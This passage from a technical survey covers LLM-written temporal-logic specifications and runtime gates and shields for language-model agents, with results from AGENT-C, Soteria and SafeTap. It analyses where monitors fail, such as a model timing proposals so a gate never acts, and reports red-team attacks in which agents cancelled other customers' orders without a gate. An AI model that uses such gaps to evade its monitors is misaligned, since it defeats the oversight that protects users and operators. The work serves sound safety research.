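Grounding lowers the scores further. English and colleagues gave GPT models the correct lifted sentences and asked them to match every placeholder to a condition. In the search-and-rescue scenario, the best attempt matched them all correctly in 69% of sentences. In the warehouse scenario, which has 80 kinds of objects, the best attempt did so in only 13%. Scores that leave out grounding can therefore greatly overstate how well a whole pipeline performs.

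Even the end-to-end figures of 46% to 60% may overstate accuracy. They nearly match another result in the same paper, the share of formulas that accept one example trace and reject another. That test is much looser than equivalence, since many wrong formulas will classify two particular traces correctly. If the end-to-end figures came from this test, that would explain how the warehouse pipeline could score 46% when its grounding was completely right only 13% of the time.

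The reference formula is sometimes open to dispute. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean in the same step, in the next step or at some later time. For "the system shall eventually reach a safe state", the reference formula in their test was GF safe, which requires the system to be safe infinitely often. The test marked F safe as wrong, though many engineers would have written it. On 36 hard requirements from nl2spec, their system scored 50.0% against the expert's formulas and 63.9% when other plausible readings also counted.

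Those figures come from a run without overlapping examples. With its full store of examples, the system scored 75.0% against the expert's formulas, because 15 of the 36 test items shared a template with a stored example. A third of that score depended on near-copies of the answers in the prompt.

Faulty test sentences can lower the scores as well. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that none of their models had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases in the benchmark. Average success rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Because every model had already failed on the reviewed sentences, the rewrites could only raise the scores.

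Some of the figures are for outdated models. English and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Quansah and Bonnah compared their system with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its lead over them is not evidence that it would beat current models. The most recent models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Schön and colleagues ran once each. GPT-6 Astra came within three points of Opus 5.5 on all three tests.

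The 74.0% for Opus 5.5 on nested formulas is not directly comparable with the 69.0% or the 48.4% for Opus 4.7, because Schön and colleagues used a different selection of formulas and a different prompt, but it suggests that nesting is still hard for a strong model. Even at 97.2% accuracy on the mine rover, about 17 of 599 commands get a wrong formula. These accuracies are averages over instructions, and statistical methods such as conformal prediction can turn them into bounds. The controller's worst-case guarantee doesn't cover the step where the model writes the formula.

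Equivalence is also a stricter test than the user needs. All these benchmarks would count G(enter ↔ open) as a failure, though the controller built from it behaves correctly. They would score it the same as a formula that lets the robot walk into the door, so an accuracy of 74% doesn't mean that 26% of controllers would misbehave. We don't yet know how many would, and Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of translation errors on controllers to future work.

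For requirements that the model had translated correctly and the software supported, the tool found a controller in 97.27% of cases, and every controller it found satisfied its specification. Errors in this pipeline therefore come almost entirely from translation rather than synthesis.

### Why automatic checks miss most errors

A pipeline can test a formula without knowing φ*. Quansah and Bonnah's system rejects formulas that no trace satisfies and formulas that every trace satisfies, since neither can be a sensible requirement. Of its outputs, 86.2% were well formed and passed both checks, but only 27.8% were correct. The paper reports that 71.6% of the errors went undetected. The 86.2% and 27.8% figures imply a larger share, about 81%, because 72.2% of all outputs were wrong and 58.4% must have been wrong and still passed.

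In a sample of 100 errors that the checks missed, 41 had the wrong logical scope, such as (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r). Another 28 came from confusing similar operators, such as "until" and a weaker version that doesn't require the awaited event to happen. These formulas are meaningful but express the wrong requirement. Both broken door formulas above would pass the same checks.

Checking several requirements together catches a few more errors. Andresel and colleagues gave their system a set of three requirements that contradict each other. With some wordings, it mistranslated "no request shall be granted" as a ban on requests. The consistency checker exposed this error only because the mistranslation conflicted with another requirement in the set, under which some request will be made.

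### What trusting the formulas costs: a hardware study

In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) measured what happens when a pipeline treats model-written formulas as correct. FCP, or Formal Context Protocol, is a method for checking AI-generated work against the original request. Shashank verified finished hardware designs instead of synthesizing controllers, but the gap between φ̂ and φ* is the same.

The study covers four designs, including a queue and an arbiter that shares a resource between clients. For each design, two Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents turned the written requirements into formal assumptions and properties without seeing the design or each other's work. Shashank compared the results with reference formulas. Software had proved that these formulas hold on correct designs and confirmed that they detect every planted defect. All 98 formalizations were well formed, and 44 (45%) were equivalent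 to the reference. The others differed in timing, in conditions and in how they resolved conflicts between requirements.

The faulty designs violated 244 requirements in total, counting each pair of a design and a requirement it breaks. A pipeline that accepts the model's formulas without checking them certifies a requirement once a prover shows that the design satisfies the model's formula for it. This rule wrongly certified 56 of the 244 violated requirements (23%), each with a valid proof that the design satisfied the formula. The rate varied widely with the agent and the design, from 2 of 20 violations for one set of formulas to 30 of 53 for another.

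One agent made the same kind of mistake as the model that assumed the door was always open. The queue's documentation forbids the producer from adding items while the queue is full, and the agent adopted this rule as an assumption. Its formulas therefore required nothing of the queue when a producer broke the rule. Checking whether the environment can obey the assumption did not reveal the mistake, because a producer can always refrain from adding items.

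Comparing two agents' formulas can reveal errors but cannot rule them out. In all 45 cases where the formulas disagreed, at least one agent had made a real error. The formulas agreed in 11 cases, and in 2 of those both were wrong. Both agents for the arbiter had read an ambiguous sentence about rotating priority literally, as shifting the priority by one position, whereas the reference required a true round robin. Neither shared mistake led to a false certificate, because the misread property failed on a correct design and another agent had already flagged the sentence as ambiguous.

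That protection isn't reliable. In a later test on code, a shop's gift cards had a $500 limit and a $5 bonus on large top-ups. Both formalizing agents and all three models that wrote the code counted the bonus towards the limit, although the request, read literally, excluded it. The protocol then certified three violations. Shashank later removed them by adding an agent instructed to adopt whichever reading the others had not chosen.

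Stricter rules for accepting a formula reduce false certificates but leave more work for people. In the hardware study, requiring proofs of both agents' formulas lowered the number of false certificates from 56 to 10. The number fell to zero when the two formulas also had to be equivalent in the context of the other requirements and the design had to satisfy all of those requirements. Under that rule, the protocol accepted only 31 of 104 formalized requirements on correct designs, and a person would have to review the rest.

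The 23% figure is specific to this set of designs. Shashank chose the planted defects, every agent was a Claude model, and a model from the same family helped write the reference formulas. Whatever the rate, a prover checks φ̂, and two models that share a misreading will produce the same φ̂.

### Whether a person can catch the error

The obvious remedy is to have someone read the formula before synthesis. *STL* (2023) observes that researchers working on generated specifications often claim that people can interpret them, but go no further than constructing the formulas automatically.

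*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand LTL. Two of the team had earlier attended a talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to the logic. The team surveyed students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had met LTL before. Error rates were quite different for reading formulas, as a reviewer does, and writing them, as a specification's author does.

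| Group | Wrong when putting LTL into English | Wrong when putting English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

So people read formulas better than they write them, which favours having the model write and a person review. The error rates probably overstate how often people misread everyday formulas, because Greenman and colleagues picked the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions in an earlier round. The participants also didn't have to compare a formula with a request, which is what a reviewer does.

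The kinds of mistake are more worrying than the rates. People's most common error when writing formulas was to leave out a G, but when reading formulas they more often added a G that wasn't there. If a model writes *enter → open* without the G, a reviewer is therefore likely to read it as "whenever the robot enters, the door is open" and approve the incorrect formula.

Many participants also misread "until". The formula p U q requires q to happen eventually, but half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 showed signs of thinking that q might never happen.

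Bayat and colleagues avoid some of these errors by using fixed rules to translate the formula back into English for the user to check. A missing G then shows up as a missing "always". But the rules translate p U q as "p holds until q holds", which in everyday English may or may not mean that q has to happen, so the user can still miss this confusion. They have not yet measured how much the user's check improves the controllers.

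Some evidence suggests that interaction helps. On the 36 hard requirements, nl2spec with the early model Codex went from 44.4% to 86.1% correct when users could correct its fragments, leaving 5 formulas wrong. Shashank instead shows the person a concrete behaviour that one formula allows and another forbids, such as a signal over six clock cycles. Judging an example requires no knowledge of LTL. The study counted the decisions this leaves for a person, up to 27 per set of formulas on the correct designs, but did not measure how long they took or how often people got them right. These examples also exist only where the formulas disagree, so they can't reveal a misreading that both formulas share.

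Some mistakes do not appear in the text that the user reviews. If grounding ties *open* to the sensor on a different door, the English version still just uses the word "open". If the model wrongly declares *open* as an output, the formula and its English version are both still correct, and a careful user will approve them.

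## The same formula with the moves reassigned to the model

A translation pipeline that declares an input as an output has made a mistake. But when a language model acts in the running system, the environment really does control some variables that a controller would otherwise set, and that change alone can make a solvable specification unsolvable.

### Four ways to divide two variables

The corridor formula is still

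φ = GF open → (G(enter → open) ∧ GF enter).

The formula φ was realizable when the door set *open* and the controller set *enter*. If a language model drives the robot instead, the model sets *enter* directly. If the model enters once at a closed door and the door stays open from then on, φ is false, and no system can prevent this. The same formula is therefore unrealizable when the model controls *enter*.

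Two variables can be divided between two players in four ways. As before, the environment moves first in each round.

| System sets | Environment sets | Realizable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *open* and *enter* | nothing | Yes | Make both true at every step |
| *enter* | *open* | Yes | Enter exactly when the door is open |
| *open* | *enter* | Yes | Open the door exactly when the model enters |
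| nothing | *open* and *enter* | No | The model can enter at a closed door |

The third row describes an automatic door. If the model keeps entering, GF enter holds, so φ holds. If the model stops entering, the door stops opening, so the assumption fails and φ still holds.

When the system sets every variable, a specification is realizable if at least one trace satisfies it, but when the environment sets every variable, all traces must satisfy it. When they share control, handing a variable to the environment can never help the system and may make a realizable specification unrealizable. Suppose the system can win while the environment sets some variable x. If the system then gains control of x, it can give x any value and respond exactly as it would have if the environment had picked that value, so it can still win.

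In *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025) deliberately reassign control of an event. In their worked example, two of a plant's three components cannot meet their goal because an uncontrollable event might occur at the start. The third component prevents that event, so Gagliardi and colleagues temporarily treat the event as controllable and solve the smaller problem. They then put it back as a transition into a dead end, which the final controller has to avoid.

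### A gate between the model and the robot

Suppose the model can only make proposals. The model sets *propose*, the door sets *open*, and a gate sees both before it sets *enter*. The gate may enter only on a current proposal, which adds the guarantee G(enter → propose). The obvious rule for the gate is

enter = propose ∧ open.

Whenever *enter* is true, both parts of the right-hand side are true, so *open* is true. This proves that G(enter → open) holds for every model, including one that proposes at random or only at the worst moments. The guarantee holds in the real corridor only if *open* matches the door's actual state and only the gate can move the robot.

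The gate keeps both safety guarantees, but it can't guarantee GF enter. If the door stays open forever and the model never makes *propose* true, the assumption GF open holds but the robot never enters. No other gate could fix this without breaking a safety guarantee, because those guarantees allow the robot to enter only when *propose* and *open* are both true, and with this gate it already enters at every such step.

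Adding the assumption GF propose doesn't fix the problem, because the door can open at every even step while the model proposes at every odd step. Both then happen infinitely often but never at the same step, so the gate never enters.

This can happen even if the model isn't hostile. Suppose it learns the door's state one step late and proposes whenever the latest report is "open". If the door alternates between open and closed at each step, the model always proposes when the door is closed.

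### What it costs to get progress back

An unrealizable specification usually needs either a weaker goal or a stronger assumption. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with a coffee maker that must grind for two steps after each button press and then brew for three without grinding. If a user presses the button twice in a row, the machine must both grind and not grind in the third step. The specification becomes realizable if it allows the machine to start a cycle late, or if it assumes that nobody presses the button during a cycle. The corridor specification has three possible repairs, each with a drawback.

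**Well-timed proposals.** Replacing the assumption with GF(open ∧ propose) requires the model to propose at an open door infinitely often, although it doesn't control the door. The gate's rule stays the same. GF enter follows immediately because *enter* is defined as *open ∧ propose*, so the progress guarantee is little more than a restatement of the assumption. Whether anyone could justify such an assumption about a language model is a separate question.

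**Let the gate remember.** Give the gate one bit of memory, *pending*, which starts out false:

- enter = open ∧ (propose ∨ pending)
- next value of pending = (propose ∨ pending) ∧ ¬open

GF open and GF propose are now enough to guarantee that entries recur forever. From any step, GF propose guarantees that a proposal arrives then or later. If the door is open when it arrives, the robot enters at once. If not, *pending* stays true until the next opening, which GF open guarantees, and the robot enters then. The robot still never enters through a closed door, because *enter* requires *open*.

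What the design loses is G(enter → propose). The robot may act on a proposal that is an hour old, when the reason for it has gone. Attempts to limit this bring the original problem back:

- If the model can withdraw a proposal, it may propose while the door is shut and withdraw just as the door opens.
- If proposals expire after ten steps, the door may open once every hundred steps, with the model proposing just after each closing. Expiry works only with a stronger assumption about the door, for instance that it opens at least once in any ten consecutive steps.

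A single bit also can't record how many proposals were made, so three proposals at a closed door lead to one entry. That is probably right for a robot but wrong for three separate payments, for example. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) counts human approvals of an agent's actions with a Petri net, a model of a process in which actions consume and produce countable marks. Each approval adds a mark and each execution removes one, so executions can never outnumber approvals. No finite automaton can enforce this rule for an unlimited number of approvals. A mark can also carry a hash of the approved item, which prevents an agent from using the approval for something else, though the hash doesn't limit how old the approval can be.

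**The gate can act unasked.** With the rule enter = open, the gate ignores the model and becomes the original corridor controller, so GF open alone is enough. A milder rule lets the model choose when to enter, but sends the robot through anyway at the tenth opening in a row without an entry. Under both rules, the robot sometimes enters when the model hasn't proposed it.

The gate must also be able to do the task. Entering a corridor takes one bit, but answering a customer's complaint takes more, and a gate that could answer complaints reliably would leave little for the model to do. Replacing an unsafe action is often easier. For example, the shields in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) can turn a robot right when its own controller would have turned left into an obstacle.

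Acting also requires better information than refusing. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, study controllers that can force an event, which pre-empts any other event that might have happened. A controller that can't distinguish two histories must issue the same command after both. A command that prevents a violation after one history may rule out acceptable behaviour after the other.

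### What a gate can enforce by refusing

The gate could always protect G(enter → open) because it could avoid a violation by leaving *enter* false. More generally, a gate can enforce a safety property against every model if the system starts in a set of states where, for every input, the gate has an output that avoids a violation and keeps the system in the set. A progress property requires something to happen, so if nothing can happen without a proposal from the model, no gate can enforce progress against a model that never makes one.

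Whether a gate can enforce a requirement depends on whether inaction can break it. This is often summed up as "gates can enforce safety but not liveness", which is nearly right, but inaction can break some safety properties too. For example, "the robot enters at least once in the first hundred steps" is a safety property by the usual definition, because any trace that violates it has done so irreparably by step 100. A model that proposes nothing still violates it, and the gate has no proposal to refuse.

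*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a tool that checks an agent's tool calls against temporal requirements. While the agent runs, ContrAgent blocks only events that would make a violation permanent. If the requirement is "every trigger eventually gets a response", no single call does that, since the response could still come later. ContrAgent therefore leaves the requirement pending and reports a failure only if the session ends without a response. Someone reading the log can then see that the agent failed to respond, but ContrAgent could not have made it respond.

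If some gate can enforce a safety property, there is a single least restrictive gate, which permits everything that any other correct gate permits. Gagliardi and colleagues point out that progress goals like GF enter may have no such controller, because a controller can put off the goal any finite number of times. In the corridor, a gate that acts unasked could wait for ten openings or for a thousand. A gate that permitted every finite delay would also permit waiting forever. The designer therefore has to decide how long the gate can wait, because the formula doesn't set a limit.

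### Controllable and uncontrollable events

Control engineers studied this division of power long before anyone gated a language model. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory in which a *plant* produces events, such as a machine starting a job or breaking down, and a *supervisor* watches them and decides which ones may happen next. The supervisor can disable *controllable* events but must always leave *uncontrollable* ones enabled. The plant then determines which enabled event occurs, so the supervisor can never initiate one.

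Let L be the set of event sequences the plant can produce, K̄ the set of acceptable sequences together with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the plant to exactly K̄ (if it isn't empty) when

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

In words, if behaviour has been acceptable so far and an uncontrollable event can come next, the result must still be acceptable.

Ramadge and Wonham's example is a maze containing a cat and a mouse. The supervisor never moves the animals. It only shuts doors, and it can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to get back to their starting rooms. In the solution, either animal may leave first. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and confines the mouse to rooms from which it can return.

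Here too, changing who controls a move can leave a problem with no solution. Ehlers and colleagues also treat their coffee machine as a plant, with recipes that call for one or two rounds of grinding. A supervisor can enforce the recipes by disabling a third round. If grinding were uncontrollable, no supervisor could prevent a third round, so none could enforce the same recipes on the same machine.

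Gu and Zhu apply this theory to language-model agents. The agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable, because the gate can block them before they take effect. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable, and so are the model's proposals.

Whether an event is controllable depends on how the system is built. If an agent sends messages through a tool, a gate can stop each one. If the model's text streams directly to someone's screen, that person may have read it before a gate could block it. To make the text controllable, the designer has to make the system hold it until the gate has checked it.

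Gu and Zhu's software-release agent shows why a gate sometimes has to refuse a step that looks harmless. Suppose that once a rollout starts, its completion is uncontrollable. An incident may then freeze all releases, and the rollout may still go live, which is forbidden. Working backwards:

1. A rollout in progress during a freeze is already lost, because completion is uncontrollable.
2. A rollout in progress before any freeze is also lost, because the incident is uncontrollable.
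3. The gate therefore has to refuse to start any rollout.

This is safe, but nothing is ever released. Gu and Zhu solve the problem by splitting the rollout into two phases, which gives the gate a step it can still block after the rollout has begun. The extra step comes from redesigning the workflow, and no improvement to the model would have provided it.

Because refusing everything can be safe, both works also require a supervisor to be *nonblocking*, meaning that from every state the supervised system can reach, some continuation finishes the task. That continuation may depend on the model making the right proposals. To show that the agent finishes with probability one, Gu and Zhu assume, among other things, that every permitted action has a positive chance of being the model's next proposal and that a refusal doesn't change those chances. They acknowledge that a real agent might repeat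 the same refused call forever or give up. Their safety theorem doesn't need these assumptions.

Refusals also cost money because each retry requires another call to the model. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a room where one action is forbidden. Suppose the agent tries to enter the room half the time and, once there, proposes the forbidden action 90% of the time. The least restrictive gate lets the agent in and then refuses an average of 4.5 proposals per run. A stricter gate that blocks entry to the room averages one refusal per run.

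### Checking a gate that already exists

If an engineer writes a gate by hand and wants to verify that it satisfies an LTL formula with every possible model, ordinary model checking is enough. The engineer describes the gate as a finite transition system with a branch for every combination of inputs. Given the rule enter = propose ∧ open and the claim (GF open ∧ GF propose) → GF enter, the checker would find the two-step loop in which the model proposes only when the door is closed.

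The guarantee covers every model because an LTL claim is about all paths. A particular model, such as one that never proposes, follows only some of those paths, and a claim that holds for all paths also holds for any subset of them.

Branching-time logics can also express claims about what remains possible. In computation tree logic, or CTL, A means "on all paths" and E means "on some path", so AG EF enter means that from every reachable state, the robot can still eventually enter. For the gate without memory, an ordinary checker confirms this, because every state has a branch on which the door is open and the model proposes. If the model never proposes, those branches never happen and the claim is false.

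In *Module Checking* (1996), Kupferman and Vardi identify this error using two drinks machines. One chooses between coffee and tea itself, and the other lets the customer choose. Their transition diagrams are the same, so ordinary tools report that both can always eventually serve tea. But the second machine will never serve tea if every customer chooses coffee.

Their remedy, *module checking*, labels each state according to whether the system or the environment makes the next move. It then requires the formula to hold however the environment restricts its own choices, as long as it always leaves itself at least one. For LTL, and for branching-time formulas that use only "on all paths", this gives the same answer as ordinary model checking. For the rest it can be much harder:

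| Logic | Ordinary model checking | Module checking |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL*, which combines both | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The exponential growth comes from the formula, which is usually short. For a fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the system.

Claims of the form "p is always still possible" are easier to check, and Kupferman and Vardi do so in linear time. A state is good if p already holds there, if the system moves next and some successor is good, or if the environment moves next and every successor is good. The claim holds if all reachable states are good. The corridor gate fails because the environment can always choose a closed door and no proposal, which leaves the robot where it was. Even the gate that acts without being asked fails, because the claim doesn't assume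 that the door ever opens.

Module checking can also be too strict, because it treats everything outside the system as one environment. If that environment includes both the model and a human operator, the claim "it is always possible to stop the agent" fails when the operator never presses the stop button, even though the gate is not at fault. The requirement is better written as G(press → F stopped), "whenever the operator presses stop, the agent eventually stops". This is an LTL formula, so an ordinary model checker can test it against every model.

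## Shields and gates built to hold for any model output

The corridor gate, enter = propose ∧ open, was simple enough to write by hand because the robot could always avoid danger by staying where it was. When a machine has momentum, or when one step commits it to the next, a gate that blocks only the dangerous move may act too late. A shield solves this by using a list, computed in advance, of the states from which safety can no longer be guaranteed, and blocking moves that could lead to them.

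In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shielding for agents that learn by trial and error. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

### Computing a shield

A small version of the cliff example illustrates the computation. A robot rolls towards the edge of a loading dock. At each step the model proposes a new speed within one unit of the current one, and the robot then moves that many cells. The requirement is G ¬fallen. A position in the game is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of cells left before the edge and v is the current speed.

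1. Software turns the formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace and enters a bad state as soon as the formula is violated. G ¬fallen needs only two states. A rule such as "an opened valve stays open for three seconds" needs more, because the automaton has to count.
2. An engineer describes how the surroundings can behave, again with finitely many states. Combining this description with the automaton gives the game graph.
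3. The algorithm marks the lost positions, starting with those past the edge. It then keeps adding positions where, for some environment input, every action leads to a marked position. From (1, 3) the robot must move at least two cells, so it is lost. From (2, 3) the slowest move leads to (0, 2), which is also lost. From (3, 3) the robot can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, and it stops exactly at the edge.
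4. When a pass adds nothing new, the unmarked positions form the *winning region*. On the dock, these are the positions with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.
5. For each position in the region and each input, the algorithm lists the actions that keep play inside the region. It also picks a listed action to replace each unlisted one.

The shield is a finite-state machine that stores these lists. At each step it reads the input and the proposal, passes the proposal if it is on the list, and otherwise substitutes the replacement.

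Suppose the robot is at (4, 2) and the model proposes speed 3. The shield substitutes speed 2 or 1, because speed 3 would take the robot to (1, 3), which is lost. A gate that checked only one step ahead would allow speed 3, since the robot would still be on the dock after that step.

The proof is by induction. Play starts in the winning region, and every executed action keeps it there, because the action comes from the list whether it is the model's proposal or a replacement. No position in the region violates the formula. This argument doesn't depend on what the model proposes, so the guarantee holds for all m and all w.

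The guarantee depends on the engineer's description of the surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues require this description to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real surroundings can do. If the dock is icy and the robot slides one cell farther than the description allows, the theorem still holds for the game, but the robot may fall off the dock.

According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), building and solving such a game takes time proportional to its number of states. This happens once, before the system runs. The game can leave out whatever the rule doesn't depend on, so a small shield can guard a complicated agent.

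### Choosing from a list or correcting the choice

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and corrects the choice if necessary. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that synthesis is the same for both, because both come from the lists in step 5.

If an agent picks from a fixed set of actions, software can disable the forbidden ones, as the library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) does. But a language model given a list of permitted actions in its prompt can still answer with something else, so a trusted component has to check the answer.

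A post-shield also needs a rule for choosing replacement actions, which the formula doesn't provide. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action that the learner rates highest. Their library also lets users set a risk threshold, so that an action with, say, a 5% chance of leading to a violation counts as safe. A formal tool still computes the shield, but with such a threshold the shield no longer gives a worst-case guarantee.

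Replacing actions works well for robots because they have a limited set of moves. *SiLR* (2026) notes that earlier shields assume a fixed action space and need either a backup policy or a model of the system's dynamics. An email tool accepts any text, so a shield can't look up the nearest harmless email to send instead. Gates for tool-using agents therefore mostly refuse a bad call and let the model try again, so progress depends on the model proposing a call that the gate accepts.

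### SafeTap: a shield for a walking robot

SafeTap, Rodríguez and Sánchez's system for turning commands into movements of a four-legged robot, uses a shield that replaces actions. They chose not to synthesize the whole controller because terrain and foot contact are so complicated that it would be too cautious, too simplified or too large to compute.

The shield sees the robot and its surroundings as two strings of bits:

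| String | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 17 bits | Current foot contacts (4), next foot contacts (4), gait (2), speed from 0 to 15 (4), turn (1), crouch (1), jump (1) |
| Surroundings | 20 bits | Terrain type (2), slope (5), obstacle distance (4), wind (4), battery (4), disturbance (1) |

This gives 131,072 possible actions and about a million possible surroundings at each step. Rules about individual bits would be unreadable, so Rodríguez and Sánchez extended LTL with comparisons between groups of bits. One rule is G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3). Others forbid galloping on slopes above level 8 and jumping when the battery is below level 2. Another requires the robot to slow to 5 or less after exceeding 10.

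The robot must also eventually return to a walk after a disturbance. The shield can guarantee this because it can set the gait itself. But the rule has no deadline, so no 1,000-step run can violate it, and counting violations can't show whether the robot follows it.

In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated commands from a person, from a second copy of the model acting as planner, or from a planner that also received explanations of the shield's corrections. Each mode ran on four simulated robots, with 120 scenarios per robot. Each scenario lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time, during which the terrain changed about 50 times.

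| Robot | Person | Planner | Planner with explanations | Any mode, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 84 | 97 | 63 | 0 |
| Research | 102 | 118 | 74 | 0 |
| Heavy payload | 136 | 151 | 98 | 0 |
| Rough terrain | 173 | 194 | 121 | 0 |
| Total violations | 495 | 560 | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the robots committed roughly one violation per scenario. With it, they committed none, as the theorem predicts. The simulator gives the shield the same discrete values that the rules mention, and the simulated slope never changes by more than two levels per step, as the example specification assumes, so any violation with the shield on would have meant a bug in the encoding, the stored table or the code that computes replacements. The experiment therefore tests the implementation and measures its overhead.

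The shield took an average of 0.095 of the 20 milliseconds available per step, which is plausible for a table lookup and a few bit operations. The reported 3.58 milliseconds for the translation model is much harder to believe, because a call to a hosted model of that size normally takes far longer. The total time per step is therefore not a reliable estimate for a real deployment.

The shield's other drawbacks were measured in a separate set of 40 scenarios per robot, which used deliberately odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are". The shield intervened at an average rate of 7.05%, and the robots' average speed fell 35%, from 10.95 to 7.08. Without the shield, the same kind of commands led to 123 violations.

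These figures are hard to reconcile. If the rate is a share of steps, the shield intervened about 11,300 times, roughly 90 times for each violation in the runs without it. Some of these interventions could be early braking, and some could be the model repeating a blocked proposal at successive steps. The violation count may also treat a long violation as one event. If these don't explain the gap, the shield is intervening far more than it needs to.

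In runs ten times as long, explaining the corrections to the planner reduced repeated unsafe proposals from an average of 42 to 17. Fewer unsafe proposals should mean fewer interruptions, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this improvement.

### AGENT-C: checking tool calls as the model writes them

A customer-service agent can do harm by using permitted tools in the wrong order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a gate called AGENT-C. Under one of its rules, the agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. AGENT-C checks ownership by querying the shop's database, because the history of calls may not show who owns an order.

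The rule language has predicates for what must come before or after a call, for sequences, and for conditions on every call or at least one call. AGENT-C applies the rules as follows:

1. The model writes a tool name and its arguments.
2. AGENT-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into first-order logic.
3. A solver looks for some continuation of the record that would satisfy all the rules.
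4. If one exists, the tool runs. If not, or if the solver gives no answer, AGENT-C discards the call and the model tries again.

With an open-weight model, AGENT-C can rewind the text to the start of the tool name. Hosted models don't expose the necessary token probabilities, so AGENT-C has to prompt them again from the start. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error message, which has no effect on the outside world.

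The main theorem is that if the record complies with the rules and AGENT-C releases a call, the record still complies with that call added. This follows directly from the algorithm, which releases a call only after the solver has found a continuation. The theorem therefore holds for anything the model writes.

Here, "complies" means only that some continuation of the session would satisfy the rules, which is again satisfiability. A shield requires the stronger condition that there is a way to satisfy them however the environment behaves.

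For example, suppose one rule requires an agent to pay for any seat it reserves, and another allows it to pay only after the customer agrees. AGENT-C would let the agent reserve a seat first, because the customer could still agree afterward. If the customer then says no, the agent can't satisfy both rules. A shield would have blocked the reservation until the customer agreed.

Kamath and colleagues' second theorem reflects this limit, since it covers only sessions that end with every obligation met. AGENT-C ends other sessions with an error. The limit doesn't affect rules about what must come *before* a call, because AGENT-C can check those when the model proposes the call.

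AGENT-C was tested on τ-bench, a benchmark where a language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and a task counts as successful only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. With AGENT-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules without AGENT-C | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
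| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The perfect scores are again expected from the theorem, but the higher success rates are an empirical finding. After a refusal, the model can do the missing step and continue, so a run that would have broken the rules can become valid. This helped the weakest model most.

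Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 attacks for each domain, in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as cancelling someone else's order. Without AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 29.4% of the retail attacks. With AGENT-C, no model carried out any attack in either domain. The checks raised Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

### Soteria: a verified plan and a monitor

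Refusals can be frequent even when nobody is attacking the system. In a small test in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a shield kept a 3-billion-parameter model out of every prohibited state, but it refused 4.6 calls per harmless episode, compared with 2.4 per episode with an injected attack. An agent that meets many refusals may fail to generate an alternative, or may already have taken steps it can't undo.

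Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a fallback plan. The model writes the plan as a small branching program before the first tool call. The program verifier Dafny then checks that every call meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan doesn't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules.

In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight checks when the customer booked but not whether any part of the trip has already been flown. Dafny rejects the plan because a rule requires the second check. The model gets the diagnosis and has up to eight retries to write a plan that passes. If none passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

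The model may also depart from the plan, so a monitor checks every call against the same rules and blocks violations. When it blocks a call, the plan shows the model which steps remain.

He and colleagues measured what each part contributes on 50 airline tasks. The figures are the number of rule violations:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
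| With verification | 10 | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans as well | 12 | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 0 |
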